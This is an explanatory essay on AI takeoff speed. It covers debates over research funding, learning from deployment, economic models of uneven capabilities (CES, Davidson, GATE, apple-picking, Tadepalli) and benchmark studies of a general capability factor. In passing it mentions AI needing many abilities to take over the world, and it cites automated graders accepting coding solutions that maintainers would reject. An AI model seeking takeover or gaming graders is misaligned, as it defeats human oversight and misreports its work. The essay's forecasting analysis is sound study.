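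Chollet didn't say how he measured progress, so the five to ten years are a guess. In the same conversation, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said he had friends who expected companies to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet thought the architecture for reasoning was the hard part, but companies have since built such systems, as Patel's friends expected. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss models that generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers this a primitive kind of search, but he says the systems that do it are no longer pure language models. Some of the money that supposedly went to language models therefore paid for work on search.

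Chollet's emphasis has changed too. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had stopped improving true generalisation. But according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, he sees the field moving towards systems that adapt to new problems on their own. If he is right, the industry has begun to change direction without a loss of funding forcing it to.

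LeCun has become more insistent. VentureBeat's *AI pioneer LeCun to next-gen AI builders* reports that, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told young developers not to work on language models because large companies controlled the field. After leaving Meta, he complained of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley in an interview reprinted in DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*. At an April 2026 lecture covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, he dismissed the hundreds of billions of dollars bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports his prediction that the industry will recognise the shift by early 2027. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, so he has a large stake in being right.

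LeCun's own career makes the argument harder to apply. He spent at least ten years trying to teach machines how the world works by having them predict video. He had little interest in language and was surprised that simple prediction worked so well on text. If he had directed the world's research budget in 2015, the approach that succeeded first might have received less money. We can't say that money has been diverted from general research without knowing which research is general, and even the best researchers have guessed wrong about that.

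The complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on that guess. LeCun told Manyika that *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design behind modern language models, had about 700 citations before its authors presented it at a conference. Other researchers could test and extend the idea immediately. When companies keep such results to themselves, several may pay to make the same discovery, and some repeat mistakes an outsider would have caught. LeCun thinks a problem as hard as human-level AI needs the whole scientific community. More money can make secrecy worse, because a company with a profitable lead has more to lose by publishing.

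### A smaller share of a larger budget

A line of research can get a smaller share of funding and still have far more money than before. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, which is under 1% of the hundreds of billions LeCun complains about, but a tenth of what Christiano thought the whole world spent on AI research and development in 2021.

The case for markets is that products bring in revenue and persuade investors that more will follow, so the total budget grows. Spending on general research rises as long as the budget grows by a larger factor than the share for general research shrinks. Suppose an AI company spends half of its $1 billion budget, or $500 million, on general research. If its products sell well and the budget grows tenfold to $10 billion, managers could cut the share for general research to 20% and still spend $2 billion on it, four times as much as before.

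The break-even growth factor is general research's old share of the budget divided by its new share. Here it is 50 divided by 20, so general research gains if the budget grows to more than 2.5 times its original size. If managers had cut the share to 5%, the budget would have had to grow more than tenfold for general research to gain. The right baseline is the budget the company would have had without the products, which may be smaller than last year's if investors were losing patience.

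More spending doesn't always buy more research, because prices rise when every AI company is hiring the same few thousand specialists and ordering the same chips. Christiano expected investment to grow until the supply of skilled people was the main limit, and he thought in 2021 that Nvidia was selling its chips at about a ten-fold markup. If prices double in the example, real spending on general research only doubles, and the break-even point doubles to five. If prices quadruple, real spending on general research doesn't increase at all.

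Ideas also get harder to find. If research output rises with the square root of spending, for instance, four times the money produces only twice the output. This makes the gain smaller but doesn't reverse it, as Chollet's claim would. If the field makes slower progress with a thousand times more people, each person now contributes less than a thousandth of what they used to, and no plausible growth in revenue could make up for that. But some of the decline would have happened anyway, since the first people to enter a field usually solve the easiest problems. Chollet would have to show that herding and secrecy caused most of it.

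Another problem with the arithmetic is that managers can't always separate spending on products from spending on general research, because much of it serves both. A data centre built to serve customers can train experimental models at night, and engineers who cut the cost of running a chatbot also cut the cost of every experiment with the same kind of model. This is a reason to think markets speed general progress, if the missing pieces of general AI run on the same chips and software. LeCun's models need different training methods and much more video, but they are also neural networks, so some of the spending on language models helps to develop them too.

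### What AI has to learn from customers

AI companies may need their customers' data as well as their money. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that companies lack the material for practising most things. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, for example, but has few step-by-step records of negotiations that show which moves worked. Reed adds that better learning methods can't extract information that doesn't exist, and that simulations can't supply it because nobody knows what customers want until they choose. He concludes that AI will master most kinds of work only through deployment in real organisations. If so, even an AI that had fully automated AI research could not quickly become superhuman at everything else.

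Coding is the main exception because programs are text, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. Predicting articles about a board game teaches a model to write about the game rather than play it. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion. Claude can write fluent strategy advice for it but isn't great at playing it.

Reed also cites how companies train models now. Mechanize, a firm that builds training exercises for AI, says each exercise takes one engineer about a week and is meant to fix one observed failure. Reed thinks companies would not need to patch skills one at a time if training generalised well. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. That would be a problem for an AI cut off from the world, which could only improve its scores on tests. Reed notes that software maintainers would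 reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of coding ability.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a similar view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Cotra. He says that AI will have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Its mistakes also have to be tolerable. He finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than ones that shop, partly because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase.

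Cotra thinks broad transfer could overcome the limit. A company might train its AI on games, code and simulations, and on work inside the company, where data is easy to collect. If this training taught the AI how to learn, it could pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples, as a capable new employee does. Companies could then build a very flexible system before much of the outside economy had used anything like it. The rest of the world would get little warning, because the useful applications would arrive together at the end.

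Narayanan named evidence that would change his mind. Strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would be strong evidence against the speed limit. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He would revise many of his views if AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams and move significant sums of money.

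Reed is probably right that today's models generalise worse than people do. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also called the generalisation of language models "inadequate". But Sutskever suspected the cause might be how companies do reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, or how they choose their data. Researchers could fix either without deploying AI across the economy.

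Reed doubts that they could tell whether they had fixed it, because he thinks judging a new learning method requires a varied set of real problems. This is the weakest step in his argument, because researchers can train a model on some tasks and test how fast it learns others it has never seen. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, takes a similar approach. According to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, it was designed to expose how badly AI models cope with novel situations, and people could master it while most AI systems could not. A high score would not prove that an AI could run a business, but it would show, without any customers, that the AI had become better at learning.

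The point about customers' preferences is stronger, since even a very intelligent AI couldn't work out what a particular hospital wants from its scheduling software by intelligence alone. But human newcomers face the same problem and usually solve it in weeks or months. An AI that learned as quickly could do so in thousands of organisations at once, and its copies could share what they found. The remaining delays would come from events that take a fixed time, such as a clinical trial or a harvest. Deployment would then slow takeoff much more in medicine and farming than in advertising or office work.

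If Reed is right about the rest, capabilities will stay fairly modular for a long time. He thinks AI companies may enter industries one by one, or buy data from firms that have it, and that what the AI learns from each industry would be mostly specific to that industry. People outside the AI companies would see takeoff coming because they would be supplying the data for it.

### Bursts of progress

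One participant in an online discussion of takeoff argued that every capability has its own easy improvements, so progress is rapid when somebody first pursues it seriously and slows as those improvements run out. Developers don't pursue all capabilities at once, since they compete for money and people. Progress should therefore be jumpy, with an ability that has barely improved for years suddenly becoming very good.

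Another participant replied that the jumps might even out. Something as hard as taking over the world requires many abilities, and if their jumps come at different times, the total could rise smoothly. How smoothly it rises depends on the number of abilities. If there are a hundred equally valuable abilities, and each jumps in a random year of a single decade, there are ten jumps a year on average. Most years have between seven and thirteen, which would look fairly smooth. With only ten abilities, the average is one jump a year, and about one year in three has none.

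Averaging also requires each ability to contribute to general progress separately. If a job is impossible until the last ability is ready, it doesn't matter how evenly the others arrived. The timing of the bursts must also be independent, which is doubtful because commercial pressure leads companies to copy one another. LeCun's herd would produce many bursts in the same few areas and leave the easy gains in neglected abilities untouched. When the herd moved to those abilities, the gains could come quickly and close together.

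This qualifies Christiano's argument without overturning it. Investment smooths out progress in the abilities customers already want, but it can also set up jumps in other abilities by drawing people away from them. Whether these jumps matter depends on whether a neglected ability is holding back the others.

### Demand for coding

Coding is hard to place on either side of the argument. Reed describes AI companies as having narrowed their focus from general intelligence to coding and AI research. On the diversion view, every robotics expert who moves to a coding team is a loss to general AI. But AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers, so better coding tools also help the people working on everything else.

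Christiano's picture of takeoff depends on this kind of feedback. He imagined AI's output doubling every year for several years, then in six months, then in three months, as AI took over the work of improving AI. Customers who want cheaper software would pay for the first part of that process, even if they didn't care about general intelligence.

When coding products draw funding away from another field, the effect on that field depends on how much of its research budget goes to programming and computer experiments. Suppose two fields each lose half their funding, and the coding products then make this work ten times cheaper. If the work made up 80% of the first field's research costs, the same research now costs 28% of what it did, and half the money buys about 1.8 times as much research as the full budget did before. If it made up only 20% in the second field, perhaps robotics with real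 machines, the same research costs 82% of what it did, and half the money buys about 0.6 times as much. Demand for coding would therefore speed up the first field and slow down the second, which would fall behind until companies had a reason to move the money back.

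## Mathematical models of takeoff with uneven capabilities

Takeoff could be longer or shorter if capabilities advance unevenly than if they all advance together. Researchers can use a mathematical model to calculate the difference, given assumptions about how fast each capability improves and how valuable it is. The calculation can't show whether those assumptions are true, so it helps to know which ones affect each result most.

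### Ten capabilities at different speeds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that general AI needs ten capabilities, and each takes ten units of progress to reach human level. If every capability gains one unit a year, all ten reach human level in year 10. Now suppose the slowest gains 0.5 units a year, the next 0.6, and so on up to 1.4 for the fastest. The average rate is nearly the same, but the second capability to reach human level does so after 7.7 years and the last after 20. Going from 20% of the capabilities to all of them takes 12.3 years.

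AI that has some of the capabilities might help people develop the rest. Suppose the remaining capabilities improve three times as fast once half have arrived, which happens in year 10. The slowest is halfway there by then, but it now gains 1.5 units a year and arrives in year 13.3, which shrinks the interval to 5.6 years.

The length of the interval depends heavily on which capability triggers the acceleration. If the trigger is coding, and coding arrives first, progress triples in year 7.1 and the interval is only 4.1 years. If the trigger is the last capability to arrive, the acceleration comes too late to shorten the interval, which stays at 12.3 years. Commercial demand for coding could therefore shorten takeoff even if it made capabilities more uneven at first.

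### When one weak capability holds back the rest

The combined value of a set of capabilities depends on how they interact as well as how many there are. Suppose a job uses two capabilities, one at level 16 and the other at level 1. If they are perfect substitutes, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other, and output is the ordinary average, 8.5. If they are complements, each contributes more when the other is strong. Output can then be modeled as the harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/16 and 1/1, or about 1.9. In this model, raising the weaker capability to 16 multiplies output by 8.5, while doubling the stronger one to 32 raises output by only 3%.

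Economists cover both cases with a single formula, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, each x is the level of one capability or the amount of one task done, and each w is a weight for that input's importance. The weights add up to 1. ρ (rho) determines how well the inputs replace one another, and is calculated from the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), as ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, users shift the ratio between them by only 0.5%.

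The teaching notes *The CES Production Function* show how familiar economic formulas are special cases of this one. Applied to capabilities at levels 16 and 1, with equal weights, they give very different results:

| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Output | Effect of raising the weaker capability to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 8.5 | 1.9 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | approaches 0 | 4 | 4 times |
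| 0.61 | −0.64 | 2.3 | 6.9 times |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | −1 | 1.9 | 8.5 times |
| 0 (Leontief: the weakest input sets output) | approaches −∞ | 1 | 16 times |

When tasks are complements, automating one of them makes it matter less. As Davidson explains, AI greatly increases the output of an automated task, so further increases add little to total output. The tasks that AI can't do then limit the total, which economists call a Baumol effect.

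### Davidson's compute-centric model

The model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of calculations used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the calculations, effective compute doubles. Davidson's best guess, according to the report's publisher, Open Philanthropy, is that training AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times more effective compute than training AI that could readily perform 20%. The length of takeoff is the time developers take to cross this gap.

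Effective compute grows when developers spend more on training, when chips do more calculations per dollar, and when algorithms improve. Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast had each of these growing by about 28% a year at first. At that pace, crossing the gap would take 11 years. The median in Davidson's simulations is three years, which requires effective compute to grow more than twentyfold a year.

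The difference arises because investors spend much more once they see what AI can do, and because AI takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson found that AI's help with research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. This help grows as effective compute increases, because developers can train AI that does more research tasks and run more copies on each task.

In a simplified version of the model, research input equals L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute available to run AI, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. Doubling C raises research input by 19% when AI does a quarter of the tasks and by 74% when it does 80% of them. Davidson estimates that AI starts to contribute more to growth than rising human investment does when it has automated roughly a quarter of research tasks, or somewhat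 more once bottlenecks are included.

Takeoff in this model is fast but has no sudden jumps. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but far too steep to ski down.

Davidson personally estimated that, if general AI arrives by 2100, takeoff has a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, a 50% chance of lasting less than three years and an 80% chance of lasting less than ten. These estimates assume a median requirement of 10^36 calculations to train general AI with 2020 algorithms. If the median were 10^31, he would put the chance of takeoff lasting less than a year at about 40% and less than three years at about 70%.

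A lower computing requirement for general AI shortens takeoff partly because it leaves less room for a gap between that requirement and the one for performing 20% of tasks. Davidson thought the systems of 2022 were still well short of 20%. If general AI needs 10^30 calculations, the two requirements must therefore be fairly close, and his best guess for the gap falls to a factor of between 100 and 1,000. If it needs 10^38 or more, his best guess rises to between 100,000 and a million. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change such assumptions, and summarises 10,000 runs with randomly chosen values.

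### How the gap stands in for unevenness

Davidson borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI's abilities are a rising flood and tasks are a landscape. AI can do any task that is under water. The water level is the same everywhere, so general ability is a single quantity in the model. Capabilities are uneven because some tasks are on higher ground than others. If some tasks are low plains and others are high peaks, AI will master many tasks long before it masters the rest.

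Davidson estimated the gap partly by comparing different kinds of task. AI has far more training data for some tasks than for others, and a driving mistake is much worse than a mistake in a draft email. Such differences suggested a gap of about 100,000. Davidson also compared human brains with chimpanzee brains, which are about a third as large. That difference might correspond to a gap of only 10 to 100, but Davidson points out that the brain comparison probably gives too small a gap because it treats intelligence as a single scale and ignores AI's uneven strengths.

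His overall best guess is 10,000, but he is very uncertain and would not be surprised by 10 or by 100 million. At the initial pace of Cotra's forecast, crossing a gap of 10 would take about three years, and crossing a gap of 100 million would take about 22.

Davidson also gives a reason why the gap could be small even if AI learns tasks one at a time. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, and every job needs 90 of them. Fitting AI into a job is awkward enough that it isn't worthwhile until AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, it won't be worth using in a typical job until it can do about 89 of the 100. If each job also needs a random set of 90, AI that can do 99 basic tasks can fully do only 10% of jobs, and learning the last task lets it do the other 90%. This works like the toolbox example, but the jump is larger because each job needs most of the basic tasks.

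The model in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* allows for some differences between fields by using separate formulas for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In the simplified version, physical equipment accounts for half the input to goods and services and 30% of the input to hardware research, but none of the input to software research. AI therefore speeds up software research most. In the full model, unlimited cognitive work would raise world output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed the same.

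Davidson also expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. If takeoff is defined as the period from 20% to 100% automation of AI research tasks, rather than of all cognitive tasks, his estimate of the chance that it lasts less than three years drops from 50% to 30%. The estimate is lower because the period starts earlier, when AI is giving less help.

The model cannot represent one kind of ability stalling while others advance. It assumes that more effective compute always brings AI closer to mastering every remaining task, whether the task involves writing a contract or predicting how a cup will fall.

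### Weak links in the economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks and so raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time.

The share of automated tasks starts to rise when effective compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same number of tasks until none are left. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that remained at the threshold. If it takes 100 million times as much, each tenfold increase automates an eighth. The size of this gap is the main influence on how quickly automation happens in *GATE*. Davidson considers it the second most important uncertainty in his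 own model, after the total compute needed to train general AI.

*GATE* treats tasks as complements, so the value of the automation depends on the remaining human work. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI does 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts. If workers all stay in their original line of work, the remaining 10% of tasks limit combined output to ten times its starting level. If they all move into the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, and the limit rises to 100 times the starting level. Users of *GATE* can choose either extreme but nothing in between.

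The planner normally knows that full automation is coming. In an optional version of the model, the planner has to consider several possible paths that look identical at first, but some later level off because AI never learns the remaining tasks. This uncertainty can delay or reduce investment. Real investors face similar uncertainty if they can't tell whether AI will gain a missing capability later or never.

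*GATE* does not distinguish mental tasks from manual ones, or routine tasks from unusual ones. Epoch AI recommends using it to look for broad patterns and considers its numerical predictions much less reliable.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Jones and Tonetti based a related model on the history of automation in the United States. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti assume that people and machines can fully replace each other within a task, but that different tasks are complements.

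When the model is extended into the future, with AI automating both production and research, growth accelerates remarkably slowly because of weak links, which are tasks that limit total output because other tasks can't replace them. This result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Past automation always left people with plenty of work, so history is a better guide to the early stages of takeoff than to the point where the last few weak links disappear.

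Weak links may also constrain some fields more than others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. The same AI could transform software design but do much less for cancer treatment if a larger share of cancer research still had to happen in laboratories and clinics.

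### Picking the low apples

Research tasks also differ in how deep an idea they need. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compare possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. AI agents, systems that carry out work on their own, can pick apples cheaply but only up to a certain height, while people pick more slowly but can reach the top.

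The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first part of the formula covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose that $1 million of human work picks half of the remaining apples. The same money spent on agents picks 90% of the remaining apples within their reach, and they can reach 60% of all the apples. After the first million, agents working alone have picked 54% of the apples and people working alone have picked 50%. After the second million, the agents have picked 59% and the people 75%. The best plan is to start with agents and switch to people when few apples remain within the agents' reach.

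Each new generation of agents therefore brings a burst of progress, which then slows to its old pace until a more capable generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the same agents again would not double the gain. Overall progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often and each human discovery may create new work for agents.

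The tree's shape differs between kinds of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty draw most of pre-training's apples near the top, because testing a change takes a long time and a lot of money. Better ways of prompting a finished model are quick to test, so more of those apples hang low. Agents could therefore make rapid progress on prompting while people still do most of the research on pre-training.

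Apples from AI research can also make the next generation of agents taller. Suppose each percentage point of the tree's height that agents gain brings enough new apples within reach for the next generation to gain another 1.2 points. Each generation then gains more height than the last, and progress sustains itself. If the new apples add only 0.6 points, the gains shrink, and total growth from an initial one-point gain levels off at 2.5 points. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured.

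### Range and efficiency

Cunningham and Shetty assume that there are always enough agents to pick the low apples, but companies need chips to run the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers.

Many earlier models add up research effort into a single total. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then have a higher total than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates what the paper calls "capability", the range of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power. If AI gets better at a task it can already perform, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

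Both the range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only the range grows, companies spread the same computing power over more tasks. If only efficiency grows, AI produces huge amounts of some kinds of research, while people have to do the rest and struggle to keep up.

Tadepalli turns this into two ratios that must both be greater than 1. The efficiency ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Recent data suggest that efficiency has been growing at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research effort at 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07.

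The ratio for range measures how quickly the limit set by human tasks rises. Tadepalli calculates it as 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5. The 1.93 is the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from better software. The 1.31 describes how rare long tasks are and implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity between tasks, which Tadepalli takes from *GATE*, and the 0.86 is again the growth of research effort.

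Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from intervals meant to cover the published evidence. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations. Only efficiency was too slow in another 37%, and only range was too slow in 7%. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support an estimate of that probability.

The growth rate of efficiency mattered most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten or more. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

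The elasticity between tasks accounted for only 2% of the uncertainty, even though it is central to Jones and Tonetti's result. This is mainly because Tadepalli assumes the human share of research keeps shrinking as AI improves, so no weak link lasts forever. If AI could never do one kind of work, the acceleration would eventually end.

The burst could still be very large. Suppose people always have to do 10% of research tasks, and they can all move into those tasks. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by about 370. The limit is a factor of 100 with an elasticity of 0.5, and a factor of ten with an elasticity of 0. The strength of the bottleneck therefore greatly affects the size of a burst, even if it has little effect on whether acceleration can continue indefinitely.

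Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of it could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking. The model also never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what would happen afterwards.

### Difficulty on a single scale

All these models simplify unevenness by placing tasks or improvements on a single scale. Davidson and *GATE* order tasks by the compute that AI needs to do them. Cunningham and Shetty order improvements by height, and Tadepalli orders research tasks by length, so that AI can do everything up to a certain length and nothing beyond it. The capabilities of real systems are too uneven to fit neatly on any of these scales.

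The ten capabilities from the start of this section show what a single scale can miss. Suppose the rate of progress triples in year 10 for every remaining capability except the slowest, which depends on data that robots must collect in real time. The ninth capability arrives in year 12.2, but the last still arrives in year 20. Going from 20% to 90% of the capabilities takes 4.5 years, and the final 10% takes another 7.8. A forecaster who assumed that the last capability would speed up like the others would expect it in year 13.3, almost seven years too early.

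Whether those years matter depends on how much a capability contributes to output before it reaches human level. In year 12.2, the slowest capability is 61% of the way there. If all ten capabilities contribute equally with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is already at 94% of the level it will reach when the slowest one is finished, so most of the impact comes early. If the work can't begin until every capability reaches human level, output is zero until year 20.

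## Benchmark studies: do capabilities rise together?

Most mathematical models of takeoff put AI's ability on a single scale. Test scores can help check whether that is reasonable. Developers publish their AI models' results on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed marking rules. In these results, the AI models that do best on science questions usually also do best at repairing software, but it is much harder to work out why.

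### One number for many tests

Suppose a class takes exams in maths and physics, and a teacher plots each pupil as a dot, with the maths mark along the bottom and the physics mark up the side. If the same pupils do well in both, the dots form a long, thin cloud. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, called the first component. A pupil's position on this line is a single number that summarises both marks. The second component runs across the cloud and shows, for example, which pupils are better at maths than their overall standard would suggest. The method works the same way with forty exams.

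The first component's share of the variance shows how much of the difference between pupils the single number captures. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation, r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A correlation of 0 means that two sets of marks are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Two exams with a correlation of 0.8 give a share of 90%. Ten exams with correlations of 0.7 give 73%, and ten unrelated exams give 10%. A study with four tests tends to find a higher share than one with forty, even if its tests are no more closely related.

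According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first component of AI benchmark scores accounts for about half the variance in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The benchmarks that contribute most to this component range from PhD-level science questions to software repairs, yet they all have positive weights of similar size. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make the pattern look neater than it is.

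The second component is much weaker, and Epoch AI could barely distinguish it from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at understanding video, at visual physics puzzles and at very hard maths. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

Epoch AI later compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in maths almost as well as its rank on another maths test would. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

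*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 156 models, each scored on ten benchmarks. It used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten tests were closely related to it.

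### Whether the common dimension is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether this pattern had changed over time. For 19 models with scores on all five core tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people taking batteries of mental tests. By this measure, overall ability accounts for most of the difference between language models, and for a much larger share than it does between people.

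Krakauer then split the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four tests that covered general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding. The right-hand column below gives a rough estimate of the average share that unrelated scores would produce with so few models.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Share expected from unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
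| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | about 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | about 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | about 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | about 60% |

The share peaked at 92% and fell to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer reads this as the start of specialisation, with models that search deeply for an answer diverging from models that recall a lot. He warns that the samples are too small to confirm it. With only four models, scores can line up by chance, so even unrelated scores would give a share of about 60%. The 64% is therefore compatible with a weakened general factor, but also with most other patterns, including unrelated scores.

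Similarity in overall ability could explain even a real decline within each period. Models released within a few months of one another are fairly close in overall ability, so their particular strengths stand out more. In the same way, height is a great advantage in basketball but predicts much less about who is best within a professional team, because everyone on the team is tall. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and kept the older ones in the sample, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout.

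Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component from the five core tests. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average is −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs, because subtracting a common dimension from five similar tests pushes the average towards −0.25 whatever the models are like. A model that is above its own overall standard on one test has to be below it on others. The grouping of the tests is more informative. Competition maths is grouped with PhD-level science, and school maths with coding, so there may be a modest distinction between hard reasoning and carrying out familiar procedures.

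### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI gives two explanations for why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the rest. Developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things.

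Test scores would look much the same whether or not the skills they measure had anything in common. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common, but developers work on all ten every year. Later models will then be better at all ten. If a model's release date accounts for 72% of the variance in each score, and the remaining variance is unrelated across tests, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.72. By the formula above, the first component's share is then 75%, the same as Haznitrama and colleagues found. The 72% figure is plausible, since Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual scores.

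Krakauer also removed the effect of time by comparing each model's scores with those its release date would predict. The first component's share on the five core tests fell from 90% to 77%. A model that beats the trend on one test therefore usually beats it on the others too, so the general improvement of models over time is only part of the explanation.

This still doesn't show that the world is deep. If a company releases a large model and a small one on the same day, the large one will usually do better at everything. That could be because a larger network has more of some general ability, or because it has room for more separate skills. Richer companies can also afford more training material for every subject.

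AI capabilities have sometimes developed separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict fairly unselected text from the web, yet they overtook specialised systems at one language task after another. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

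Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which Reed also pointed to, is stronger evidence. But such data might also improve a model broadly. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they can't have been trained on and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, though, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual.

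For takeoff, the main difference between the two worlds is whether skills improve when nobody is paying for them. In a deep world, a company that improves its coding model for commercial reasons also brings every neglected ability closer to human level, while in a contingent world those abilities stay where they are. Epoch AI would still expect broad progress in a contingent world, but only while growth and investment allow developers to keep paying for each improvement. Benchmark averages would rise smoothly in both worlds, since few people build benchmarks for abilities that nobody wants.

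### Which models and tests are in the sample

The general factor describes the models tested, which are nearly all generalists. AlphaGo can't answer science questions, and a world model that only generates scenes can't repair software, so neither appears in the data. If researchers added a few hundred specialist systems, with a score of zero on everything outside their specialities, the first component would explain less of the variation in scores. This is a fair objection to using these studies as evidence about AI as a whole, but it matters less for whether a single large model's abilities improve together.

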